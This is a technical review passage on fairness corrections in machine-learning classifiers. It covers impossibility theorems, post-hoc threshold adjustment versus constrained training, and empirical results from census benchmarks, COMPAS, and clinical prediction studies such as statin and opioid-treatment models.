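Woodworth and colleagues drew the opposite lesson and argued that developers must account for fairness while training the model. Their procedure still includes a post-hoc correction. The developer splits the records in half and uses the first half to train the most accurate model whose true and false positive rates differ between groups by no more than a small amount. The developer then uses the second half to correct the remaining gap with the method of Hardt and colleagues.

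The second step loses little accuracy because the first has already narrowed the gap. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if neither rate differs between groups by more than α, an optimal correction adds at most α to the error rate. A hospital whose model has gaps of three percentage points would therefore lose at most three points of accuracy by closing them completely. The yes/no model above had gaps of 100 points, so the bound allows a loss of up to 100 points.

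The second step is also necessary because a model that meets a fairness limit on its training records may violate it on new patients, and a more complex model can violate it by more. With two groups and a yes/no output, the correction has only four settings to estimate, so it generalizes much better. Both steps need enough records of the rarest combination of group and outcome, such as infected patients from a small minority. Detecting a gap half as large requires about four times as many of these records.

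Training under a fairness constraint can be computationally difficult. Woodworth and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard for computers, finding a nearly optimal linear predictor with nearly equal error rates can take exponential time. Developers therefore settle for approximate solutions. In the experiments of *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), training under constraints could reach higher accuracy, but it usually could not narrow the gaps between groups as far as post-hoc correction did. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the training problem, whereas a computer can solve the correction problem exactly.

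Whether correcting afterwards loses more accuracy than training for fairness depends partly on the fairness standard. Woodworth and colleagues also propose a weaker standard than equalized odds, called equalized correlations. It limits how strongly a score may correlate with group membership, given how strongly the score and group membership each correlate with the outcome. For linear models judged by squared error, the best predictor under this standard is a simple adjustment of the best unconstrained one. In that case, correcting afterwards loses no more accuracy than training for fairness, even if the model is far from Bayes optimal.

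### Why calibrated scores cannot have equal error rates

Some losses arise whatever the order of work, because an institution asks for standards that conflict. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk by COMPAS. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend about equally often in both groups. Chouldechova shows that both findings had to be true together. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV the share of its flagged members who have the outcome. Then, by simple counting,

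False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is each group's base rate. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the false positive rate must be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. For example, if 65% of flagged defendants reoffend in both groups and the true positive rate is 60% in both, the false positive rates are 34% and 21%. Changing the threshold cannot remove the conflict. A court could equalize the error rates, but defendants rated high-risk would then have a different chance of reoffending in each group.

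Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that the same conflict applies to the scores themselves. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a calibrated score cannot give groups the same average score both among people who have the outcome and among people who don't. These three conditions conflict even if they only have to hold approximately.

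Pleiss and colleagues plot this result on a graph with false alarm on the horizontal axis and missed risk on the vertical axis. In a group with base rate μ, missed risk equals false alarm times (1 − μ)/μ, so all of the group's calibrated scores lie on one straight line through the origin. In Broward County, the line's slope is 0.96 for Black defendants and 1.56 for white defendants.

The lower end of each line, at the origin, is a perfect predictor. The upper end is a score that gives everyone the group's base rate, so it doesn't distinguish between individuals. The more a score varies within the group, the closer it is to the origin and the lower both kinds of error are. A developer who keeps the score calibrated therefore cannot reduce false alarms within a group by accepting more missed risk, or the reverse. The developer can only move the score along the line, by adding or removing information.

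For both kinds of error rate to be equal, the two groups must be at the same point. Their lines have different slopes and meet only at the origin, where both error rates are zero, so only a perfect predictor qualifies. Matching just one kind of error is much easier, because a vertical or horizontal line can cross both groups' lines. Matching a single weighted sum of the two errors is also much easier, but matching two different weighted sums again requires a perfect predictor.

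These theorems still allow some combinations of calibration and equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) requires calibrated scores but equal error rates only for the decisions based on them, and works out when such scores exist. When they do, a doctor could read a score as a probability, and the hospital could apply the same threshold to every group and still have equal error rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the impossibility results from particular combinations of standards to every finite list of standards. It also proves that when base rates differ, removing all traces of group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, removes everything that helps to predict the outcome.

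### Withholding information from the better-served group

A developer may still want scores that stay calibrated and match on one kind of error. Calibration matters in court, according to Pleiss and colleagues, because if a score meant different things for Black and white defendants, judges would have an incentive to consider race when they read it. Their method replaces randomly chosen scores in the better-served group with that group's base rate, which raises its error rate until the two groups match.

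First the developer chooses a cost, which is any weighted sum of false alarm and missed risk. Let g₁ be the cost for the worse-served group, g₂ the cost for the better-served group, and g* the cost the better-served group would bear if everyone in it received the base rate. The share of its scores to overwrite is

α = (g₁ − g₂) / (g* − g₂).

Suppose the cost is 0.30 for the worse-served group and 0.20 for the better-served group, and that giving everyone in the better-served group the base rate as their score would raise that group's cost to 0.50. Overwriting every score would therefore add 0.30. The developer needs to add only 0.10 to match the two groups, so they overwrite one third of the scores. The worse-served group's cost stays at 0.30. If it had been 0.55, the method would have failed, because overwriting every score would have raised the better-served group's cost to only 0.50.

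Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated alternative to the lottery makes fewer errors, assuming that the developer cannot improve either group's original score. To avoid the lottery, a developer could drop an informative test result from the scores of everyone in the better-served group. Patients with identical records would then get identical scores, but the group would have to lose at least as much accuracy as with the lottery.

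The first of the three datasets used to test the method contained census-style records, and the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The method could equalize how often high earners were missed among women and men, but this widened the gap in false alarms and increased the total error. This follows from the geometry, since moving a group up its line increases both kinds of error.

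The heart-disease data covered 906 adults at four locations, and the aim was to treat middle-aged and older people alike. Pleiss and colleagues weighted missed risks three times as heavily as false alarms, because delayed treatment is worse than an unnecessary check-up. The two groups had almost the same weighted error rate before any correction, so equalizing it required little change. This was the only one of the three experiments in which the method added little error, and it is therefore weak evidence that such corrections preserve accuracy in medicine. The two groups also still had different mixtures of errors, which the weighted rate does not show.

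On the COMPAS data, the method could not work. Pleiss and colleagues wanted to equalize false alarm, the average score of people who did not reoffend, between Black and white defendants. But the average for Black defendants who did not reoffend was higher than white defendants' base rate of reoffending. Even if the court had replaced every white defendant's score with that base rate, the average for white defendants who did not reoffend would still have been lower. Two other methods, one that constrained training and one that corrected the output, matched both error rates, but their scores were no longer calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that the most meaningful improvement would be better data or more informative features for Black defendants.

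Even where the method works, their objection to coin tosses in health care and criminal justice still applies. They suggest that institutions may do best to choose either calibration or equal error rates instead of compromising between them.

### Changing the base rates

All of these results take the groups' base rates as given. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) ask what happens if people choose their behaviour based partly on how an institution will classify them. Taxpayers, for example, may be more honest if honesty makes an audit less likely. The institution can also change the stakes, meaning how much better off a person is with a favourable classification than with an unfavourable one.

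Let r be the stakes for a group. Suppose honest members receive the favourable classification at rate T and dishonest members at rate F. Honesty increases a member's expected reward by r × (T − F), so a member will be honest if the cost of honesty is no greater than that. The group's base rate of honesty is the share of members who meet this condition, and the institution can raise this rate by raising r.

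Penn and Patty use this to avoid the impossibility result. The institution first equalizes T and F across groups with a randomized post-hoc correction, then sets the stakes for each group so that the base rates become equal. With equal base rates and equal error rates, a favourable classification is also equally likely to be correct in every group.

In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the cost of honesty averages 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. Without incentives, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second would be honest. If T − F is 0.5, setting the stakes at 0 for the first group and 2 for the second makes 50% of each group honest. The same classification then has consequences only for members of the second group. Penn and Patty prove that stakes have to differ in this way whenever the cost of honesty is higher throughout one group's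 distribution than the other's.

Equal stakes are sometimes enough. In a second example, the groups' costs are spread differently, and strong incentives of the same size bring both groups to 84% honesty. In a third, the only equal stakes that work punish honesty, which falls from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both. Making the groups' statistics match in this way is an extreme form of levelling down.

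Penn and Patty present their construction as proof that the conflict can be avoided and do not recommend it for any particular use. It requires people to know roughly how the classification works and to be able to change the outcome it predicts, so they exclude medical diagnoses and past criminal records. A patient cannot respond to a change in the hospital's threshold by choosing not to have a bloodstream infection, so the conflict in the ward remains. Future offending may respond to penalties, but if avoiding it is harder throughout one group than the other, a court would have to attach different penalties to the same risk rating depending on the defendant's group.

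## What comparisons on benchmark data show

Woodworth and colleagues built their counterexamples by hand. To find out how often such losses occur in practice, researchers test competing methods on the same public datasets, called benchmarks. Most are tables of facts about people, from sources such as government surveys, loan files and court cases.

### Correcting the most accurate model

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained about 11,000 models on six datasets. Five came from the American Community Survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million people. The tasks were to predict income, employment, health insurance coverage, changes of address and commuting time. The sixth came from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey and had about 49,000 people. The task was to predict who would use medical services at least ten times in a year. Cruz and Hardt ran each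 of the first five tasks once with four racial groups and once with two, which made 11 evaluations in all.

The researchers trained 1,000 models for each evaluation. They used four standard algorithms, alone and combined with five fairness methods that change the training data or the training process, and tried 50 random settings of each combination.

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons often put post-hoc correction at a disadvantage. Researchers usually corrected a model until its error rates were exactly equal across groups, then compared it with methods that left some difference in error rates and so lost less accuracy. These comparisons also used different underlying models, so a fairness method could look better only because its model produced better scores.

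Cruz and Hardt call the remedy unprocessing. It takes a model trained for fairness and sets group-specific thresholds to maximize its accuracy, ignoring parity. Suppose model A is 82% accurate with a gap of 30 percentage points in error rates, and model B, trained for fairness, is 79% accurate with a gap of 5, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 81%, then A has the better underlying scores, and correcting A until its gap is also 5 points should leave it at least 79% accurate.

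In each evaluation, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one, regardless of its gap. They then corrected that model to every gap size, in steps of one percentage point, using records kept out of both training and the final test. In all 11 evaluations, the corrected versions were at least as accurate as every other model at every gap size, within the 95% confidence intervals.

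On three of the five census tasks with four racial groups, the most accurate model used a fairness method. The method made the model's scores more accurate, and the researchers could then correct those scores like any others. Extra computation may explain some of these gains, because some fairness methods took at least ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. The post-hoc correction usually took a few seconds.

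This result follows from Hardt and colleagues' theorem if the scores are close to true risk. Cruz and Hardt think gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, probably gets close enough on large tables like these. They are less sure about small datasets. The medical survey had the widest confidence intervals of the six, and its scores may have been further from true risk. Cruz and Hardt tested no images or text, and they could include only methods with usable public software. Some of the tests were also easy because the most accurate model already had a small gap. With only Black and white respondents, its gap was below 10 points on four of the five census tasks, and below 1 point on two.

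In Cruz and Hardt's experiment, post-hoc correction appears to be no worse than the alternatives for large tables of records. They acknowledge that this does not settle whether anyone should equalize error rates at all. Even the most accurate way to reach parity may lose a lot of accuracy. A hospital that objects to the loss would gain nothing by switching to one of the other methods tested, and would have to relax the parity standard or improve the scores. Relaxing the standard can also remove the need to make some decisions at random, as allowing a gap of 5 points did in one of Cruz and Hardt's examples.

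### Thirteen points or three

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured the loss on four of the same census tasks. An equalized-odds correction narrowed the error-rate gap between groups defined by race and sex together by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points, both in the whole population and in whichever group the model served worst. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell by 5.7 points in the population and by 3.2 in the worst-served group.

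The two measures conflict because the correction added a parity requirement and also changed which kind of accuracy the decisions favored. The ordinary model used its default threshold, which suits plain accuracy. The correction software chose the thresholds with the highest balanced accuracy among those that satisfied parity.

Choosing a threshold to improve balanced accuracy instead of overall accuracy can reduce overall accuracy even without a parity requirement. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 have the outcome. With a high threshold, a model correctly flags 60 of them and wrongly flags 40 other people, while with a lower one it correctly flags 140 and wrongly flags 200. Lowering the threshold reduces overall accuracy from 82% to 74% but raises balanced accuracy from 62.5% to 72.5%.

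Each measure implies a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Plain accuracy suits a threshold of 50%, while balanced accuracy suits one equal to the base rate. The base rate in this group is 20%, so balanced accuracy counts a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that would treat at 10% risk should prefer the lower threshold here, but a study that reported only accuracy would show a loss of 8 points.

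Tomar's figures therefore put rough limits on the accuracy lost by enforcing parity. The 13.3 points probably overstate the loss in plain accuracy, because the software did not optimize for plain accuracy. The 5.7 points probably understate the loss in balanced accuracy, because the ordinary model could have scored higher on that measure if someone had tuned its threshold for it. Both averages include runs in which Tomar withheld some or all of the race and sex labels, so an institution with complete records might see different losses.

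The other methods in the study appear to have reduced accuracy far less, but they also narrowed the gap much less. Reweighing the training data lowered accuracy by about a hundredth of a point and narrowed the gap by 0.4 points. Comparing that loss with the 13.3-point loss is the mistake Cruz and Hardt warn about, because the two methods reached very different degrees of parity.

Tomar concludes that the correction levelled down, since the worst-served group did not carry an unusual share of the loss. When the thresholds narrowed a gap by race or by sex by at least one point, they made things worse for groups defined by both race and sex in 94% of cases. But the same pattern appeared 55% of the time when Tomar compared two ordinary models from repeat runs of the audit, so much of the 94% may be noise. Only 1.7% of these corrections kept accuracy within one point of the ordinary model's. Among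 those, the pattern appeared 62% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 55%.

### When a correction widens the gap

The software can also fail to produce the parity it is designed for. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports eight evaluations of one tool, the ThresholdOptimizer in the Fairlearn package. The evaluations used data from COMPAS, census incomes, bar exam results (twice), consumer loans, agricultural business loans, school mathematics results and the medical-expenditure survey. The manuscript's heading names the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, but that alone does not establish that the journal has accepted it.

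Narla tested two or three models in each evaluation, for 21 combinations of model and evaluation, and measured the gap in flagging rates between the groups the model flagged most and least often. Asking for demographic parity narrowed this gap in 9 of the 14 combinations where it started above 20 percentage points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5 points.

The five failures among the large gaps came from the way Narla measured the gap or chose the thresholds. Four involved COMPAS or the census data, where a few people could determine the result. The COMPAS test records included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so changing one decision could move the Native American rate from 0% to 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the correction narrowed the gap for all six models on these two datasets.

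The fifth failure involved a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, applied to the school results. The model fitted its training records perfectly, and Narla had chosen the thresholds on those same records. The thresholds worked badly for new pupils, and the gap grew from 24 points to 36. Choosing them on records not used for training reduced the gap to less than 1 point. The same change reversed a failure in the medical survey.

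There is little evidence that corrections harm nearly fair models. One of the three gaps that widened grew only from 1.8 points to 1.9. The other two came from the agricultural loans, where the groups were types of business. The larger of these grew from 0.9 points to 3.1.

Narla could calculate the accuracy cost in five of the eight evaluations. The gaps below are differences in flag rates, in percentage points.

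| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, gradient boosting | 34 | 1 | 15.9 |
| Bar exam, logistic regression | 33 | 1 | 14.8 |
| Bar exam, random forest | 34 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Medical survey, three models | 7 to 9 | 1, 1 and 25 | 7.1 to 13.3 |
| School results, gradient boosting | 24 | 22 | 7.6 |
| COMPAS, three models (groups of 30 or more) | 20 to 39 | 16 to 20 | 3.5 or less |
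| Census income, three models (groups of 30 or more) | 28 to 30 | 8 to 18 | 3.5 or less |

These losses do not rise steadily with the amount of parity gained. Three models closed almost the same gap in the bar exam data, yet one lost 1 point of accuracy and another lost nearly 16. Much of the larger loss may have occurred because Narla's tool also maximized balanced accuracy, while the original models used their default thresholds. Narla acknowledges that separating this effect from that of the parity requirement would take a comparison with a model tuned for balanced accuracy alone. Unprocessing is designed to provide this kind of comparison.

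In the consumer loan data, the change of aim had a large effect on predictions. One model had predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest quarter. The correction made the rates nearly equal, but it also raised them from less than 4% to about 40% in all four quarters, when only 20% of borrowers in the data had defaulted.

### Models that get worse for every group

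The random forest's failure on unseen pupils is one example of a wider problem with models that fit their training records almost perfectly. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in classifiers that recognized features such as eyeglasses in photographs of faces, comparing people the dataset labelled male with everyone else. The fairness methods they tested narrowed the gaps in error rates but reduced accuracy for both groups, especially the group on which the classifier had performed better.

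Zietlow and colleagues explain this by dividing each group's error into three parts. N is error from inconsistent labels, B is error that the model makes systematically, and V is the extra error that comes from applying what it learned from a limited set of images to new ones. The gap between two groups is then

Gap = |(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|.

A simple model makes many systematic errors that are visible in the training records, so a developer can shift them from one group to the other during training. A large image classifier makes almost no systematic errors, and when each image has only one label, N also drops out of the calculation, so the gap reduces to |V₁ − V₂|. A constraint on the training images has almost nothing to correct, because the model classifies nearly all of them correctly.

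The methods can still narrow the gap on new images by making the classifier worse. A model that guesses at random has the same true positive rate in every group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. Zietlow and colleagues suspect that some methods work by adding noise or unsuitable synthetic images to the training.

Zietlow and colleagues had more success with better synthetic images. In one experiment, they divided people into four groups by sex and by whether they had the feature in question, then generated extra images for whichever group the classifier was serving worst. Accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. In another experiment, with two groups and fewer training images, they generated extra images for everyone. Overall accuracy and accuracy in the worse-served group both rose by about 0.2 points, but the gap in true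 positive rates widened from 23.2 to 24.7 points. They recommend judging a model by its accuracy in the group it serves worst, because a developer who looked only at that gap would have rejected a change that improved accuracy for both groups.

This study tests only methods that act before or during training, so it is not direct evidence against post-hoc thresholds. Thresholds chosen on separate records, as in Cruz and Hardt's experiment, avoid the specific fault that Zietlow and colleagues identify, but these thresholds can still level down, as Tomar later found on census data. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* adds that a model too simple to treat the groups differently may not level down.

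### When the number of places is fixed

Corrections have reduced accuracy much less in programs that help a fixed number of people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined four such settings. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going to jail. San Jose, California, had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect for safety. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support 10,000 students who might drop out. The fourth setting was an imagined program to advise 1,000 school fundraising projects on a crowdfunding site.

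Rodolfa and colleagues set group-specific thresholds that equalized true positive rates without changing the number of people or buildings selected. They measured precision, the share of selections that had the predicted outcome. To imitate real use, they chose the thresholds on earlier records and tested them on later ones.

The original models had large gaps between groups. In the Kansas data, the true positive rate was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and the correction brought the two rates close together. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings, and none of the changes was statistically significant. More complicated methods, which picked the best model for each group separately, did no better.

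When capacity is fixed, a correction loses little precision only if the people who gain places have nearly the same risk as those who lose them. Suppose the Kansas program moves 50 of its 500 places from people at 50% risk to people in another group at 45% risk. On average, it would reach 2.5 fewer people who would otherwise go to jail, so precision would fall by half a percentage point. The earlier ward with 800 courses of antibiotics lost much more because the hospital had to take courses from patients at 40% risk and give them to patients at 10%.

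Even a small loss of precision can matter, since one point in El Salvador is 100 of the 10,000 places. All four programs offered help or inspections, so equalizing true positive rates suited their purpose. A bail court would be more concerned with false positives, and it usually has no fixed number of people to detain.

A method that ignores the number of places available may also change how many people are selected. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six post-hoc methods on the records of 168,550 students at a college in Ontario. The college had bought its prediction system and could not alter the model, so the researchers built a replica and adjusted only its outputs. To equalize predicted success rates across groups, one method flagged about half of all students as at risk, far more than advisors could see.

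Two other methods widened the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students. They treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, and so gave more favourable predictions to international students, whom the model already predicted to succeed more often. One method raised the predicted success rate of international students from 92% to 96%, while the rate for domestic students stayed at 76%. This made struggling international students less likely to hear from an advisor. When McConvey and colleagues set the two methods to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, one narrowed the gap by almost half and the other changed nothing.

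### Survey records and real decisions

Benchmark results are limited by what the outcome label measures. The medical-expenditure survey counts visits to doctors and hospitals, so a sick person who cannot get an appointment looks like someone who needs little care. Equalizing true positive rates for that label would make a model equally good at detecting heavy users of care across groups, but it may not make the model equally good at detecting illness. Narla hoped to include clinical records but did not get access to them in time.

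Cruz and Hardt excluded the COMPAS data because other researchers had found that its variables contained measurement errors and that its inputs included information about the outcome. The small accuracy losses Narla found on COMPAS are therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy a court would lose by applying a correction.

Past decisions also affect the outcomes on record. The Ontario college had run support programs, but McConvey and colleagues had no records of which students received help. A student who graduated because an advisor stepped in appears in the data as someone who never needed help, and a model that flags that student is counted as wrong. The same can happen with a patient who recovered because of early treatment. If a judge kept a defendant in jail, the record cannot show what would have happened on release.

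The scores in these studies also do not reflect the harm of each mistake. An error about commuting time counts as much as an error about income, and neither is comparable to leaving an infection untreated or jailing someone for a month. Because nobody acts on benchmark predictions, these experiments cannot test whether doctors and judges would follow or overrule a corrected recommendation.

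## What studies of patient records show

Researchers can use patient records to test fairness methods on predictions of death, readmission and heart attack instead of income and commuting time. The studies described below are retrospective and calculate how a model would have classified patients whose treatment was already over, so none of the methods changed anyone's care. One team tested its thresholds on simulated patients.

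### Penalties that made predictions worse for every group

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah ran the broadest of these comparisons in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020). They used American records from 198,644 patients at Stanford's hospitals, 26,170 intensive-care patients in Boston and about 8 million people in an insurance database. They predicted deaths, long hospital stays and readmissions within 30 days, and compared groups by race and ethnicity, sex and age. Not every database had every outcome and attribute, which left 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

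They did not correct finished models. They trained neural networks to minimize

prediction error + λ × difference between the groups' scores,

where a larger λ gives parity more weight. They measured the difference in two ways for each of three standards (demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds) and tried ten values of λ for each.

A threshold correction equalizes error rates at the threshold where the hospital acts, but these penalties pushed the groups towards equal rates at every possible threshold. For equalized odds to hold at every threshold, the groups' whole curves of true positive rate against false positive rate would have to coincide, so the model would have to rank patients equally well in every group.

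The original models' ROC curves differed substantially between groups. The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome scores higher than one who doesn't, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For readmissions at Stanford, it was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. Unless training can improve the ranking of Black patients, the curves can coincide only if the model ranks everyone else worse.

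With few exceptions, raising the penalty for unequal opportunity or unequal odds steadily worsened performance in every group. Calibration generally worsened too. Before the penalties, the readmission model's average error in predicted risk was below one percentage point in each racial group, though that is not negligible when only about 5% of patients are readmitted.

Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects. One raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. But Stanford's records included only 7,813 Black patients, 5.8% of whom were readmitted within 30 days, so the tenth of the records set aside for testing contained about 45 readmissions of Black patients. The reported margins of error reflect differences between ten trained models, not the chance of drawing an unusual test sample, so the gain may not be real.

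Sometimes a penalty did not improve parity. For example, the strongest equal-opportunity penalty widened the difference between men's and women's readmission scores. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that penalties may reduce accuracy more than methods that impose parity as a strict constraint.

The study provides little direct evidence about post-hoc correction. Group-specific thresholds don't change the order of patients within a group, so they cannot lower the group's AUROC. The results are stronger evidence against retraining as a remedy, because the penalties made the scores themselves less informative. Adjusting thresholds cannot restore the lost information, whereas a hospital can undo a threshold correction by returning to the old threshold.

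### What a treatment guideline assumes about the score

American guidelines use a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, including heart attack and stroke, to help decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. Intermediate risk begins at 7.5% and high risk at 20%. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) used these thresholds in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* to measure what patients gain or lose when a model guides the decision.

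The researchers estimated from trial results that a moderate dose of a statin lowers ten-year risk by 27.5%. Treating 1,000 people at 7.5% risk would therefore prevent about 21 of the expected 75 events. If 7.5% is the right threshold for treatment, benefit and harm must balance there, so treating 1,000 people must do harm equivalent to about 21 events. The same arithmetic gives the value of treating people at other levels of risk.

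| True ten-year risk | Events prevented per 1,000 people treated | Net gain after subtracting harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | −7 |
| 7.5% | 21 | 0 |
| 10% | 28 | 7 |
| 20% | 55 | 34 |

A doctor who follows the guideline assumes that the score is the patient's true risk. Suppose a fairness penalty has distorted a model, so that people in one group with a 10% risk score 7%. The doctor won't offer them statins, a loss equivalent to seven events per 1,000 people. If people in another group with a 5% risk score 8%, the doctor will treat them, with a similar loss. The doctor would have no reason to suspect either mistake, because 7% and 8% are ordinary scores.

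Parity penalties tend to cause this sort of distortion because they pull the groups' scores together when the true risks differ. In the insurance records that Pfohl and colleagues used, the estimated share of people who had a cardiovascular event within ten years ranged from 7.9% among Asian women to 15.0% among Black men.

Pfohl and colleagues explain that enforcing equalized odds or demographic parity can reduce utility by moving the threshold, distorting the scores, or making the model less informative. The first two can have the same effect. If people in one group have a 10% risk but receive a score of 7.5%, a doctor who treats at 7.5% is using a 10% threshold for that group. If the hospital instead explicitly set a 10% threshold for the group and left the scores alone, its doctors would make the same decisions, but they would still see the correct risk and could discuss it with the patient.

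A model can be miscalibrated even without a fairness correction. In the earlier diabetes example, a model that ignored race misjudged risk for Asian and White patients. *Designing equitable algorithms* estimates that nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening expected to benefit them, and about 9% of White patients would undergo one expected to do them more harm than good. Group-specific thresholds could correct many of these errors.

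Pfohl and colleagues tested whether training for fairness helps patients, using records of 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease or statin prescriptions. They compared an ordinary model with separate models for each group, models penalized for unequal performance, models penalized for violating equalized odds, and models trained to do as well as possible on whichever group they performed worst on. The groups included people with diabetes, kidney disease and rheumatoid arthritis, as well as those defined by race, ethnicity and sex.

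The fairness methods typically did not improve predictions or net benefit for any group compared with ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold, whether or not the ordinary model's error rates differed between groups. As in the earlier study, the methods acted during training, so the experiment does not measure the cost of a post-hoc parity correction.

The conclusion assumes that the records measure the outcome equally well in every group and that the hospital can treat everyone above the threshold. The first assumption fails when, for example, cost is used to measure illness. About 82% of the patients also had incomplete follow-up, because they left the insurance plan, died or started taking statins before the ten years ended. Pfohl and colleagues gave extra weight to similar patients with complete records, which works only if the records capture whatever made some people more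 likely both to drop out of the data and to fall ill. If doctors prescribed statins early to patients who worried them for unrecorded reasons, the estimates could be too low.

The review *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the study by Pfohl and colleagues as advice to set thresholds after training instead of building fairness into training. Pfohl and colleagues do set thresholds after training, but for a different purpose than Hardt and colleagues do. They choose a threshold to suit patients' preferences, the effectiveness of the treatment and the calibration of the score. If the scores are calibrated and the treatment has the same benefits and harms in every group, every group gets the same threshold and error rates stay unequal.

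This advice is harder to follow when resources are scarce. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after a hospital introduces a model, and trying to raise the lowest. A hospital with enough resources can both do this and maximize total net benefit by using the best model for each group. If resources are too limited, the hospital has to set treatment thresholds above the clinically best one, and it may choose to keep the worst-served group's threshold closer to that level than other groups' thresholds.

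Suppose a clinic has 1,000 courses of a drug with the same benefits and harms as the statin. Group A has 1,000 people at 20% risk, and group B has 1,000 at 10%. Giving every course to group A produces a net gain of about 34 events prevented in that group and none in group B. Moving 200 courses to group B reduces group A's gain by about 7 and gives group B a gain of about 1.4. The total falls, but everyone treated still benefits on average, whereas many of the parity corrections in the earlier ward gave antibiotics to people who were better off without them. A clinic that aims to raise the net benefit of the group that gains least also never has a reason to harm group A without helping group B.

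### Equal error rates in opioid treatment

Researchers have also tested post-hoc thresholds on real patient records. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* covers 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States, all ending between 2015 and 2019. The researchers predicted whether a patient would drop out early, which happened in 54% of episodes, and whether treatment would last more than 180 days. A clinic could use such predictions to decide who gets reminders, counselling or help with transport.

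The gaps in this study were large, whereas the heart-disease data used by Pleiss and colleagues had needed little correction. The best model, which used gradient boosting, flagged far more Black patients than White patients as likely to drop out. The researchers then applied Hardt and colleagues' equalized-odds correction.

| Predicting early dropout | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
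|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 56% | 62% | 79% | 62% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 37% | 57% | 38% |
| Share of decisions correct | 62.3% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 61.6% |

The bottom row is calculated from the error rates and the dropout rates, which were 53% for White patients and 60% for Black patients. Accuracy across all patients fell only from 62.6% to 62.4%, but it fell by almost 3 points for Black patients and rose slightly for White patients, who make up 84% of the data.

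Whether Black patients were worse off overall depends on what the clinic does with a flag. For every 1,000 Black patients, the corrected model flagged about 102 fewer of those who would drop out and 74 fewer of those who would not. If a flag brings help, the correction reduces net benefit unless the clinic would offer that help only to people with at least a 58% risk of dropping out. Few clinics would require so high a risk before making a reminder call. If a flag instead brings closer supervision of doses, which patients may resent, they could be better off without it.

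The false positive rate is hard to interpret because the researchers counted patients as dropouts only if they chose to leave. Patients who died, went to jail or were expelled for breaking the clinic's rules counted as not having dropped out. If the model flagged one of them, that was a false positive, even though the patient may have needed help as much as anyone. Some of the 74 alerts that the correction removed could therefore have been useful.

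Removing race from the model's inputs narrowed the gap in false positive rates from 27 to 16 percentage points and barely reduced the model's ability to rank patients, with AUROC falling from 0.689 to 0.688. More than half of the gap remained because other facts in the record vary with race.

For predictions of who would stay beyond 180 days, the researchers' methods reached parity in very different ways.

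| Predicting a stay of over 180 days | Accuracy | Largest gap in error rates (points) | True positive rate, White | True positive rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65.9% | 23.5 | 29% | 53% |
| Reweighted training data | 65.8% | 7.9 | 32% | 40% |
| Training under a constraint | 65.7% | 0.8 | 33% | 33% |
| Group-specific thresholds | 62.6% | 0.9 | 62% | 63% |

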